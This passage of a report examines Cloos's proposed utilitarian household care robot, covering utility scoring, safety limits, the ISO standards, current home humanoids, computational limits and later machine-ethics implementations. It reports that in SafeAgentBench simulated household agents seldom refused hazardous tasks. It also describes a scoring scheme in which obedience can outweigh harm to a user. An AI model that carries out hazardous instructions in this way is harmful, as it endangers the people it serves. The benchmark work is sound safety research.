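There are far too many combinations of readings to score one by one, so Cloos proposes a multiattribute utility function, which scores each aspect of an outcome separately and then combines the scores. He describes the damage from a repeated stroke as "cumulative negative utilities". He gives no formula for combining the scores, and the simplest formulas fail at the lower end of the scale.

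If the robot adds the scores, a fever at −800 and an injury at −700 come to −1500, which is worse than death at −1000. If it averages them, a person whose temperature has just reached 108°F while three other vital signs are still perfect scores (−1000 + 3 × 1000) ÷ 4 = +500. Converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplying them avoids both results. The fever and the injury become 0.1 and 0.15, which multiply to 0.015, just above death, and any fatal reading makes the product 0. But multiplication can count one illness twice when two readings have the same cause, as when a fever brings a fast pulse, which it usually does.

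### Functioning, pleasure and happiness

The numbers are also meant to measure different things in different versions. For version 1.0, Cloos adopts what he calls a eudaimonic approach, after the Greek word for happiness or flourishing. He borrows a definition of well-being from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, "the degree to which a person is fully functioning". He adds, following the philosopher James Griffin, that basic needs such as health and safety matter morally because of their link with proper functioning. This is how he gets from the medical fact that a certain blood pressure is normal to the claim that the robot ought to protect it. He then narrows functioning to what a wearable monitor can detect.

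Vital signs miss much of what affects a person's welfare. A broken wrist raises the pulse for a while, but the monitor doesn't show that the patient can't cook or get dressed without help for weeks. It also misses loneliness, failing eyesight, memory loss and most pain that has lasted for months. Other readings would mislead the robot. Climbing the stairs raises the pulse and blood pressure, so a robot that scored every departure from the resting optimum would count exercise as a decline in health and a heavy dose of sedative, up to a point, as an improvement. The designers could correct for this by telling the robot what the user is doing, but then the score would no longer come from vital signs alone.

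Cloos also doesn't make clear whether the robot scores a person's condition or a change in it. He measures improvement and deterioration against the user's own baseline, but places outcomes on the scale by their distance from the optimum for the species. If a user's blood pressure has been at Cloos's threshold for hypertension, 160/95, for years, the user has not changed by the first measure but is well below +1000 by the second. The robot might ignore the condition or treat it as a standing problem, depending on which measure its designers programmed.

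Cloos describes version 2.0's move to Bentham's standard of pleasure and pain as an expansion of the earlier notion, which was based on functioning, but the two standards can conflict. Someone recovering from a stroke may have to do painful daily exercises to regain the use of an arm. A robot that considers only functioning will encourage the exercises and give the pain no weight. A robot that follows Bentham will value the arm only for the pleasure it brings or the distress it prevents, so it has little reason to recommend the exercises if the user has got used to managing with one hand and is as cheerful as before. A robot that combined the two standards would need an exchange rate between them, and Cloos does not propose one.

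His tools for version 2.0 are also hard to combine. Kahneman's experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure of each moment, added up over time, while a standard gamble measures a person's preferences. A patient who would rather bear some pain than take a painkiller that clouds the mind may be choosing lower experienced utility, and a robot that maximises the patient's pleasure would recommend the painkiller.

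The RAND 36-item health survey, which Cloos suggests as the questionnaire, mostly asks people about the past four weeks, so the answers depend on memory. It produces eight separate scores, including pain, energy, physical functioning and emotional well-being, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Health economists had already derived a single index from a shortened form of the same questions by putting standard gambles to members of the public. That index would have given version 2.0 a scale of preferences, however, rather than the scale of pleasure that Cloos wanted. He doesn't say how version 3.0 would measure happiness.

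### Penalties and limits

Once safety has a score, the robot can trade it for other things on the scale, as Cloos intended. A negative reward is a penalty that a larger benefit can outweigh. A restriction on movement like the Care-O-bot's is instead a safety constraint, a limit the robot may not break for any benefit, however much time it would save.

In the mopping example, suppose guests are due and the designer values punctual housework so highly that waiting carries a 30-point penalty. Suppose another designer, who prefers limits, has forbidden any action with more than a 0.005 chance of causing a fall.

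| Action | Chance of a fall | Expected utility, waiting free | Expected utility, waiting costs 30 | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop now | 0.015 | 976 | 976 | no |
| Ask, then wait | 0.001 | 998.4 | 968.4 | yes |

With penalties alone, the robot now mops at once, because mopping at once scores 976 and waiting scores 968.4. Even if a fall scored −1000, the same as death, mopping at once would still score higher, at 970 against 968. The robot would wait only if a fall scored below about −1143, or below about −3286 if waiting lost 60 points. The designer would have to revise the penalty whenever the benefits grew. Under the limit, the robot could not mop at once in any of these cases.

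Limits fit into the same mathematics as the Planner. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP and adds a separate cost C and a budget d. The program looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E stands for the expected value and t counts the time steps. In the example, C is 1 when the user falls and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 1 and at most one fall per job, the second expression is simply the chance of a fall. Cloos does not discuss this form, although mathematicians had developed it before 2005.

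Because the budget limits only the average risk, it can allow a much higher risk on some days. With a budget of 0.005, the best policy in the example is to mop at once on two days in seven, picked at random, and to wait on the other five. The average chance of a fall is then (2 × 0.015 + 5 × 0.001) ÷ 7 = 0.005, but on the days the robot mops at once, the chance is three times that. To keep the risk within the budget every day, a designer has to apply the limit to each action separately. Even then, small risks add up. A robot that mopped daily with a 0.005 chance of causing a fall each time would have an 84% chance of causing at least one in a year. A careful designer would probably limit both the risk of each action and the total risk over time.

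A utilitarian can object that limits sometimes do harm. Suppose the user has collapsed and the robot can bring oxygen only by squeezing past the chair, with a 0.01 chance of knocking the user to the floor. If delay carries a 0.1 chance of death, the robot should obviously go, but a limit of 0.005 forbids it. The designer could lift the limit in emergencies, but the robot would then have to judge what counts as one. The 0.005 limit is also as much a judgement as −800, but it is one the user can discuss, since most people can form a view on one fall in 200 moppings and few could say whether −600 is the right value for a fall.

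A cap on arm speed still works when the robot misreads the scene, but a limit on the chance of a fall may not, because it depends on the robot's estimate of that chance. If the robot estimates a 0.05 chance that the user will cross the wet floor when the real chance is 0.3, it will calculate the chance of a fall as 0.0025, which is within its limit, and mop at once.

### The safety standard for personal care robots

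Cloos noted in 2005 that industrial robots had safety standards but personal robots had nothing comparable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) filled the gap in 2014 with ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices*. It covers robots that carry people, robots that support their movements, and "mobile servant robots", which fetch things or exchange information. A robot that mops and makes tea would be a mobile servant robot. The standard excludes medical devices, so it would probably cover the Utilibot's chores but not its treatment of strokes and heart attacks.

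ISO defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Expected utility combines the same two quantities, but a robot's manufacturer uses them differently. It must first make the robot safe by design, for example by choosing features that remove a hazard. It then adds protective measures, such as sensors that stop the robot, and finally tells the user about the remaining risks. Design comes first because safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. The manufacturer must also prove that the remaining risk is acceptable. This depends on the robot's application and intended use, so its usefulness may well affect the judgement. But people make that judgement in advance, and the robot does not make it again in each situation.

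Several of the rules are limits of the kind that Cloos called hard coding. ISO defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a given point on the robot may reach without creating an unacceptable risk, and it defines a force limit in the same way. A robot may also slow down or change course when it detects a person in one zone around it, and stop when it detects a person in another. The standard gives no universal figure for a tolerable collision, because in 2014 there were no complete and internationally recognised data on pain and injury limits. Manufacturers must show that any figures they borrow suit the case.

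The standard also requires manufacturers to consider how uncertain a robot's autonomous decisions are and what hazards a wrong one could cause. *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the example of a robot that carries people and should check that its passenger is properly seated before it moves. Such a check is a precondition for action, and no score can outweigh it. The guide also points out that the standard is voluntary, though a court could use it as a benchmark after an accident, and that it does not cover ethical issues. A manufacturer could therefore meet the standard with a robot that has no ethical theory, or with one that maximises expected utility within its limits.

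ISO reviewed the 2014 edition in 2020 and kept it in force. In June 2026 a replacement, *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting approval. It extends the rules from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses, but still excludes industrial and medical robots. The draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024 keeps a section on autonomous decisions and adds one on cybersecurity and privacy. Under that draft, manufacturers also work out how reliable a safety control must be from the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. A companion ISO guide gives worked risk assessments for high-risk and low-risk servant robots.

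Cutting the power is a less dependable safeguard for robots that balance on two legs, because they can fall on someone. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that an ISO working group is writing a separate standard for industrial robots of this type, including humanoids, and aims to publish it around May 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that their use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, through methods such as collision avoidance, yielding mechanisms and controls that cope with a fault or a fall, and fewer dealt with standards or ethics.

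## What did these proposals assume a robot could perceive, predict and compute?

Penalties and limits both depend on the robot's own estimate of what its actions will do. In 1991 Gips wrote that a machine would need ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the result of each action, and evaluate that result in order to reason about consequences. He acknowledged the "extreme difficulty" of prediction, but he placed the system's ethics in the method of evaluation.

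The assumptions that Cloos made fourteen years later can be sorted under the same headings.

| Gips's requirement | What Cloos assumed |
|---|---|
| Describe the situation | Vision, a map of the house, tracking of one user, a wireless monitor on the user's body, and a laboratory home with enough sensors to show every relevant state |
| Generate actions | A library of chores broken into steps, four emergency actions, and hands able to carry them out |
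| Predict the results | Probabilities from medical experts, case studies and statistics, adjusted to the user |
| Evaluate the results | A scale from −1000 to +1000 |

Cloos worked out the scale himself and took most of the rest from other people's work. He supports each of the six general abilities he assumes with one reference to work published between 2000 and 2003. Several laboratories had each solved one of the problems, but a Utilibot would need all the solutions working together in one kitchen. If each ability worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, all six would work together only 74% of the time (0.95 to the power of 6).

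### Seeing the house and the person in it

NEO, a humanoid robot made by the American company 1X, is the closest thing to a Utilibot's body on sale in 2026. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It goes beyond what Cloos hoped for in one respect, since his robot needed a scanner to identify household products. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that NEO has fish-eye cameras, four microphones and a built-in large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and that it can remember where its owner left the keys.

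Watching a person's health is harder. Cloos expected the robot to notice pale skin and heavy sweating, and he believed such signs, combined with vital signs and risk factors, would let it judge a person's health "with a high degree of certitude". 1X sells NEO for housework, and some of its features would get in the way of a medical role. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that 1X promises to blur people in the video it shows to remote operators, and that owners can mark rooms the robot must not enter, such as the bathroom. These are sensible privacy protections, but an operator looking at a blurred face can't see that one side has drooped, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't help somebody who has fallen there. NEO's battery also lasts only about four hours, so it would spend part of each day and night charging.

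The assumption that the user would wear a health monitor has held up better. Cloos relied on a NASA device, and many people now wear a watch that records a simple ECG, checks the pulse for atrial fibrillation and detects hard falls. The Apple Heart Study, which reported in 2019, enrolled about 419,000 people, and about 0.5% of them received a warning of an irregular pulse. Among those who then wore and returned an ECG patch, the patch detected atrial fibrillation in 34%. The other warnings may still have been correct, because the condition comes and goes. When a warning came while the person was wearing the patch, the patch confirmed it 84% of the time.

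A watch that detects a fall can call the emergency services if the wearer stays still for about a minute. It does part of the Utilibot's job with a timer, without calculating utility.

Heart attacks and strokes are harder to detect. Doctors look for heart attacks with a twelve-lead ECG, but a watch records only one lead. Cloos planned to use two changes in the ECG as evidence of a stroke, but many people have a stroke without either change. The robot would have to combine weak evidence, as the User Network was meant to do, and it would have less evidence than Cloos supposed.

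### Doing the chores

A robot could meet all four of Gips's requirements and still drop a cup, because they cover reasoning but not carrying out the chosen action. Cloos addressed physical execution only with the phrase "task manipulation" and a reference. Execution has proved to be one of the harder parts of building such a robot.

The Wall Street Journal tested NEO for a day at the company's headquarters in October 2025. According to SlashGear, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did. SMARTmania describes an early press trial, apparently the same one, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Because a person was making the decisions, those times reflect the limits of the robot's body and of remote control. At that speed, it would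 take about as long to fetch an aspirin in an emergency as it took to fetch the water.

1X is open about its use of human operators. An owner who wants NEO to do a job it hasn't learned can book a session with an employee, who guides the robot through it and so helps to train its software. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that NEO would do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. But in 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggested that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds alone, and added that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, also tells customers that most tasks will need remote operation. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) described new hands that can sense touch and control their grip, but judged that the robot still lacked the reliable autonomy needed for everyday chores.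 In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still presented NEO as a robot that is on sale but works under an operator in a headset.

These are journalists' accounts of one product, and several rely on the same test in 2025, but results from simulations are consistent with them. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, researchers competed to program a simulated robot to do 50 long household tasks, and the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Such scores can rise quickly, and simulated kitchens differ from real ones, but a robot at that level could not be trusted to mop, make tea and clean a counter unsupervised.

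Remote operation also changes who makes the decisions. While an employee is steering, the employee decides whether to carry the kettle past the user, and a program like the Wellnet could at most issue a warning or block the movement. In an emergency, though, the employee may not be connected. SMARTmania reports that the owner has to schedule each session and then admit the operator by voice or phone, and someone who has collapsed can do neither. The robot itself may also fail if the connection drops. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that fell over on camera in December 2025, apparently because its operator had disconnected.

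1X has blocked its first owners' robots from cooking anything, which would probably rule out making tea on a stove, one of the Utilibot's three chores. Cloos called this kind of limit hard coding. 1X chose it instead of having the robot weigh the risk of a burn against the pleasure of a cup of tea.

### Foreseeing harm

Cloos's robot could take account of a danger only if its designers had entered it in a table. Today's robot software can learn about many dangers from text and pictures without anyone listing them, which removes much of the work he foresaw. Two benchmarks test how much it has learned.

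Researchers at Google DeepMind released the first, ASIMOV, in 2025, and based some of its questions on hospital injury reports. They asked models whether an action in a given scene was acceptable, and their best method agreed with human judgement about 84% of the time. Sheng Yin and colleagues released the second, SafeAgentBench, in December 2024. They gave simulated household agents 750 tasks, some harmless and some hazardous, and measured how often the agents refused the hazardous ones. Even when they described the hazardous tasks in detail, the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the time.

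The results aren't directly comparable, since the tasks and models differ. ASIMOV prompts the model to judge an action, while SafeAgentBench tests whether an agent following an instruction will notice the danger unprompted, which is what a household robot nearly always has to do. Newer models have probably improved on both figures. But even a robot that always recognised a hazard, such as the drain cleaner under the sink, would not have the probability of harm that the Wellnet needs.

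### Aspirin and oxygen

One table entry in Cloos's emergency instructions is wrong. His "non-threatening" actions for a person with a stroke include giving aspirin and oxygen, and he writes, citing a 1997 manual on cardiac life support, that 160 to 325 mg of aspirin "greatly reduces" the risk of reinfarction and of death. The dose and the word "reinfarction" suggest that advice on heart attacks ended up in the entry for strokes. Chewing an aspirin is still standard first aid for most people with a suspected heart attack.

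Whether aspirin is likely to help a stroke patient depends on the cause of the stroke. About 87% of strokes in the United States come from a blocked artery and about 13% from bleeding, and the share of bleeds is considerably higher worldwide. Aspirin makes clotting less effective, which helps with a blockage but may make a bleed worse. Doctors cannot reliably tell the two apart by symptoms, so hospitals scan the brain first. American guidelines recommend aspirin within 24 to 48 hours of a stroke caused by a blockage, and later for patients who have received clot-dissolving drugs. They also recommend checking that a patient can swallow before giving anything by mouth, because a stroke can weaken the throat and cause choking.

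The evidence does not support routine oxygen either. In the Stroke Oxygen Study, a British trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2017, routine low-dose oxygen did not reduce death or disability after three months. Guidelines now recommend oxygen when the level in the blood is low. This mistake would be easy to fix, because the monitor that Cloos chose measures blood oxygen. The designers could have the robot use the mask only when the reading is low.

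The aspirin entry is harder to repair. The two largest trials, with about 40,000 patients between them, found that early aspirin prevented about 9 deaths or further strokes per 1,000 patients during the hospital stay. That benefit is small but worthwhile for such a cheap drug. Aspirin's effect on strokes caused by bleeding is uncertain. Doctors in those trials mistakenly gave it to some of the roughly 800 participants whose strokes turned out to be bleeds. Those patients did no worse than similar patients who did not get aspirin, but there were too few of them to rule out moderate harm.

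Suppose that survival after a stroke scores +400 on Cloos's scale and death −1000, a difference of 1,400 points. A designer who reads "greatly reduces" literally might assume that aspirin lowers the chance of death by 10 percentage points, which gains 0.10 × 1400 = 140 points. A more careful designer separates the two kinds of stroke. For a blockage, aspirin lowers the chance of death by 1 percentage point, roughly in line with the trials if every event they counted was a death. For a bleed, it raises the chance by an amount the designer has to guess. The robot doesn't know which kind of stroke it is facing, so it weights the two effects by 0.87 and 0.13.

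| Action and table entry | Change in chance of death | Points gained over giving no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin at once, "greatly reduces" | −0.10 | +140 |
| Aspirin at once, bleed risk up 10 points | −0.0087 + 0.0130 = +0.0043 | −6.0 |
| Aspirin at once, bleed risk up 5 points | −0.0087 + 0.0065 = −0.0022 | +3.1 |
| Aspirin in hospital, after a scan | −0.0087 | +12.2 |

With the first entry, the decision looks easy and the robot gives the aspirin. With the others, the choice between aspirin at once and none at all depends on whether aspirin raises the risk in a bleed by more than about 6.7 percentage points, and nobody has measured that increase well. In a country where 30% of strokes are bleeds, the threshold falls to about 2.3 points. Waiting for the scan is better than either, and the delay does little harm, because the trials allowed doctors up to 48 hours to start aspirin. The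 robot can choose to wait only if somebody has included "leave the aspirin to the hospital" among its options.

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and policy iteration would find the best policy for the first entry as reliably as for the last. Cloos's laboratory test, in which the user acts out a stroke, would not expose the error, because the robot would recognise the stroke and give the aspirin as planned. Gips located the ethics in the evaluation of outcomes, but a robot that correctly rates death as very bad may still harm the patient because its information about a drug is wrong.

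Cloos also notes that a stroke can change the ECG in ways that resemble a heart attack. These changes are particularly common when there is bleeding around the brain. A robot that relied heavily on the ECG might diagnose a heart attack, correctly follow the advice for one, and give aspirin to a person with a bleed. The robot could avoid most of this risk by calling for help first and asking the dispatcher about the aspirin, but a human would then be making the prediction. Gips had suggested something similar in 1991, when he wondered whether an ethical reasoner might serve best as an adviser.

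### How much is there to calculate?

Even if every entry is right, the designers still have to keep the number of states small enough for the program to handle. Cloos's sample query to the User Network involves six yes/no variables: stroke, earlier stroke, diabetes, hypertension, a changed ECG and numbness. Adding heart attack, arrhythmia, chest pain and sweating makes ten. For the house, the program might track a wet floor, a lit stove, leaking gas, carbon monoxide, food on the counter and whether the robot is spraying. It might also track whether the user is in the kitchen, whether the user is awake, whether the robot is near the phone and whether it has called for help, for a total of twenty variables.

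Twenty yes/no variables give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. A robot that always knows which state it is in can handle that many. Storing one utility for each state takes about 4 megabytes. With ten actions, each leading to about ten possible next states, updating every utility once takes roughly 105 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

Each new variable doubles the number of states. Cloos names four extra conditions for version 2.0 (diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, choking and drowning). One is already on this list, so they add three variables and multiply the number of states by eight. A second person with ten health variables would raise the original twenty variables to thirty, giving about 1.07 billion states. At forty variables there are 1.1 trillion states, and the table of utilities alone fills 4.4 terabytes. Planners can often avoid listing every state,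 because most variables affect only a few others, but this helps only when the house divides into nearly separate parts.

The number of possible action sequences also grows quickly as actions are added. Stenseke's *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024) gives the example of an agent with four possible actions, each usable once. The agent can choose 15 different combinations, or 64 if the order matters. The Utilibot has four emergency actions: calling for help, giving aspirin, giving oxygen and sending the vital signs. Adding its three chores raises the number of ordered plans to 13,699, and twelve actions would allow about 1.3 billion.

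The POMDP in version 2.0 creates a larger difficulty, because a robot that is unsure of its state has to plan for each series of readings it might receive. Suppose that every minute it either calls for help or waits, then gets a normal or abnormal reading. A three-minute plan has to specify one action for the first minute, one for each of the two possible readings after that, and one for each of the four possible pairs of readings. That makes seven choices with two options each, or 128 possible plans. A ten-minute plan contains 1,023 choices, so there are 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, about 9 followed by 307 zeros.

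Good algorithms reject most of these without examining them, but every algorithm has limits, and Stenseke collects the proofs. With no end point, finding the best policy for a POMDP is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. With a fixed end point, computer scientists believe that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Exact calculation in Bayesian networks is similarly hard, and so, in general, is approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy. Particle filtering, the approximate method Cloos chose, therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty.

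These results apply to the worst case. Planning in a particular kitchen may be much easier than the hardest problem of its size, and robots do use approximate POMDP planners. Stenseke describes conditions that make approximation fast, one of which is that no probability in the network is close to zero. But a home monitor works mainly with probabilities close to zero, since strokes, gas leaks and house fires are all rare in any given minute. Designers could simplify the network until it ran quickly, but they would have no guarantee that it still represented the real causes.

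Rules seem to need less computation than utilitarian reasoning, but they save time only after the robot has recognised that they apply. Stenseke reports a result by Lindner and colleagues that a program can check a plan against a list of forbidden actions in time proportional to the plan's length, while checking whether the plan is permissible on utilitarian grounds falls into the same hard class as the POMDP with an end point. Checking "Never spray food" takes one step, but the robot must first be able to tell a bowl of wax fruit from a bowl of real fruit, which brings back the problems of perception.

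### A standard of rightness or a method of deciding?

Cloos distinguished between a criterion of rightness, the standard that determines whether an action is right, and a decision procedure, the method used to choose an action. For example, the best route to the station may be the quickest one even if a traveller finds it by following the signs rather than timing the alternatives. Cloos was answering the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who had argued in 2000 that a machine cannot calculate all the consequences of its actions.

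The reply is philosophically respectable. Stenseke notes that the classic utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick did not present their principle as a strict decision procedure either. The reply also succeeds as a defence of the theory, because there can be a best action even if nobody can calculate it.

But Allen, Varner and Zinser were asking how to build a machine, and a machine needs some method for making decisions. Cloos chose expected utility, which still requires most of the calculation. His robot could do the sums because he limited the problem to one user, three chores and three emergencies. The distinction between criterion and procedure allows these simplifications but does not show that they are good ones. The question is then how far the simplified calculation takes the robot from the best action, rather than whether the robot can calculate everything. Stenseke makes a similar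 point by asking what a moral theory is for if it cannot guide decisions.

One answer is that researchers can still use a criterion to compare procedures after the event. They could put robots with fixed rules in a thousand homes and robots with planners in another thousand, then count the injuries over a year. They would not have to predict anything, and the planners would only need to do better than the rules, or than people, who can't calculate all the consequences either. But the trial would miss effects that take more than a year to appear. If a robot does the housework so well that its owner stops climbing the stairs and carrying shopping, every day looks like a gain because a tired person has avoided a chore and a risk, but the loss of strength may not lead to a fall for years.

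Such distant effects matter to the objection only if they don't cancel out. Nobody has any reason to think that mopping on Tuesday rather than Wednesday will make the next century better or worse, so a robot can reasonably ignore the next century when choosing a day. The owner's declining strength is a foreseeable effect that doesn't cancel out, and a robot that looks only an hour ahead will always miss it.

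*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) defines this gap mathematically. It takes the true value of an action to be the discounted welfare that follows from it without any time limit, summed over everyone affected and the relations between them. A real agent works with a simplified version, whose breadth is the number of people and relations it represents separately and whose depth is the number of steps it looks ahead. In the paper, "regret" is the true value lost by acting on the simplified version. In Cloos's terms, the true value is the criterion, the simplified calculation is the procedure, and regret measures the gap between them.

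In their worked example, five people are linked online: two extremists, two moderates and a go-between who connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the go-between. A sanction immediately reduces a person's polarisation but causes resentment, which spreads slowly through that person's contacts. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Steps looked ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the go-between too |
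|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three, and its regret is about 0.32. An agent that looks far ahead but lumps the go-between together with the extremists has the same regret, because it has to treat all three alike and can't choose the better action. Both agents know the true welfare function and calculate correctly, so the whole loss comes from what they leave out. The example uses figures chosen to produce a reversal, and it doesn't show how often one happens in practice.

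They also model the amount of computation a calculation needs as αb + βbHᵖ, where b is the breadth, H is the depth, and the other letters are constants. With a fixed amount of computation, more breadth means less depth. If 60 units are available and every constant is 1, a robot that represents a single user (b = 1) can look 59 steps ahead. With two people and the relation between them (b = 3), it can look 19 steps ahead, and with a family of five and all ten of their relations (b = 15), only 3. The formula is a simplification chosen for convenience, and a faster computer would let the robot look further ahead in all three cases. Still, it suggests that adding a second person, as Cloos planned for version 3.0, would reduce how far ahead the robot could look, when it would already be struggling to perceive its surroundings through its sensors.

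Kanwal and colleagues describe act utilitarianism as a strategy of high breadth and moderate depth, which suits large groups whose members affect one another only weakly. A household, by contrast, is small, and its members affect one another all day. The first Utilibot, with its single user, fits their sketch of utilitarianism poorly and comes closer to what they call care ethics, which concentrates on a few close relationships. They warn that these sketches are caricatures. A designer also can't use their framework to work out how large a particular robot's regret is, because that requires the true value of the robot's actions, which Allen, Varner and Zinser said no machine could calculate.

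## Has a utilitarian robot been built and tested?

Researchers have built robots and simulated agents that choose actions by scoring their consequences, and have called several of them utilitarian. They tested them on small, simplified problems, such as keeping someone away from a hole in the floor. The Utilibot itself appears in later surveys as a design on paper.

### The Utilibot after 2005

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for attempts to put ethics into machines and reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems. They classified nine papers as consequentialist, including those on the Utilibot and Jeremy, and considered the Utilibot an uncontroversial case. They also called the Utilibot "top-down", meaning that its designer started from a theory and translated it into a program instead of letting the machine learn from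 examples. They listed its evaluation as "none" and wrote that Cloos's description "seems a realistic thought experiment" and draws on earlier research for the features the robot could have.

Tolmeijer and colleagues included papers that described a system in enough detail for somebody to build it, even if no working system existed. They kept only the most comprehensive paper when an author had written several on similar systems. Their choice of the 2005 paper suggests that they had found no fuller account of the Utilibot by 2020. One could still exist in a thesis or unpublished work, which they excluded.

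More than half of the other papers also had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked example. About a quarter of the projects used a real or simulated robot. The researchers had no agreed benchmark, and to create one they would first have had to decide whether the public, experts or the law should determine the correct answers.

In 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman modelled two moral dilemmas using POMDPs, a method Cloos had planned to use in version 2.0 of the Utilibot.

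### A home robot that scores Asimov's laws

The system closest in purpose to the Utilibot came from a group at Dong-A University in Busan, South Korea. It runs on Soar, a general-purpose reasoning program in development since 1981. Soar matches if-then rules to the current situation and, when several actions are possible, uses stored preferences to choose between them.

Van Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of a Refusable Human-Robot Interaction Task with Humanoid Robot*, first connected Soar to a small humanoid that obeyed six spoken commands. If its camera had seen an X, which stood for danger, the robot refused the command "go" and said it could not do it. Once it saw an O, it walked again. The group reports that the robot responded correctly when they mixed the commands and symbols in any order. But it did not calculate welfare, and a person had to hold up the X to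 signal danger.

In the same year, Van Dang, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied home service robots in *Application of soar cognitive agent based on utilitarian ethics theory*. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the robot has information about a family's members. When somebody makes a request, the program gives each possible response a utility under each of Asimov's laws and chooses the one with the highest total. The robot can obey, refuse or suggest an alternative.

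Adding the scores removes the laws' order of priority, so a high enough score for obedience can outweigh some harm. As a hypothetical example, the robot could give cake to a user with diabetes who asks for it.

| Response | Preventing harm | Obeying | Protecting itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the cake | −4 | +5 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse | +2 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Offer fruit | +2 | +1 | 0 | 3 |

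The robot offers fruit. If there is no fruit in the house, it brings the cake, although Asimov's ranking of the laws would require it to refuse. The third law adds the robot's own safety to the total. If the cake were upstairs and the robot might fall on the way, fetching it would get a negative score in the third column, and a large enough negative score would stop the robot from going. Tolmeijer and colleagues list no evaluation of this system.

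The group's next version, described in *Application of modified Asimov's laws to the agent of home service robot* (Van Dang, Jun and colleagues, 2018), gave the robot a fixed order to follow and changed the laws so that it selects a food, or recommends a different one, to suit the user's health. Its rules for food and emergencies use priority values that reflect the family's circumstances and the level of the emergency. A utilitarian could accept such priorities if they depended on how much each person would benefit, for example by serving someone with low blood sugar first, but not if they depended on a person's rank in the family.

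The group concluded that the robot's reasoning was "logically and ethically valid" and that it complied with both the original and the modified laws. The experiments show that the program followed its rules, but not that anybody ate better or became healthier. Scheutz (2017) wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture, the class of software that includes Soar, had even rudimentary moral competence at the time.

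### Robots that simulate the next few moments

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, concentrated on prediction. His robots have a "consequence engine", a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that runs inside the robot. Before it acts, the robot does the following:

1. It simulates each of its possible next actions.
2. It estimates what each action would lead to, for itself and for a person nearby.
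3. It uses a set of safety rules to choose between the actions.

Winfield, Blum and Liu published the first experiments in 2014. The robot had to work out how to stop a "human", played by a second robot, from falling into a hole in the ground. Its rules were very similar to Asimov's laws, and the team ran an experiment for each law. As in Asimov's scheme, the robot's own safety counted, but it couldn't outweigh a person's.

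In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield says that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, after reading his paper, described the robot's ethics as consequentialist. She thought he could claim that it attends to one kind of moral consideration, without claiming that it can choose the right action all things considered. He calls the robot an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow the harm-minimising rules in its program and cannot justify its choices afterwards. He also argues that consequences are a practical basis for a robot's ethics because a simulation can estimate them, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues supports his point about virtues, since it found no pure virtue-ethics system, but not his point about duties, since it lists fifteen duty-based papers and only nine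 consequentialist ones.

Simulation removes some of the work that Cloos left to his designers, such as looking up the probability that a person walking towards a hole will fall into it. The robot can instead extend the person's path and see where it ends. This works for movement over a few seconds, but it would not help a robot foresee a stroke or a poisoning. The welfare scale is also very simple, because it mainly measures whether the person ends up in the hole.

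Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield extended the method to several people in 2015. Their example system adds up the bad outcomes and minimises the number of people harmed, which is closer to a utilitarian sum. They also wrote it so that a model checker, a program that checks all of a system's possible behaviour, could verify that it meets its specification. This verifies the robot's decisions but not the accuracy of its predictions.

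A robot can fail to save anyone when several people are in danger, even if its calculations are correct. Suppose it stands halfway between two people who are walking towards the hole, has time to reach only one, and repeats its simulation twice a second. Both rescues have the same score, so a tiny sensor error may send the robot to the left and, half a second later, to the right. It could go back and forth until both people have fallen in. The designers could prevent this by programming the robot to keep to its first choice unless another becomes clearly better. It would then save one person, although it would no longer take the highest-scoring action at every moment.

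Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) later based their robot's design on the theory that people think by simulating actions and perceptions. In their experiment, one of two destinations was dangerous, and the robot had to intervene to protect a second robot that represented a human.

### A robot that explains its verdict

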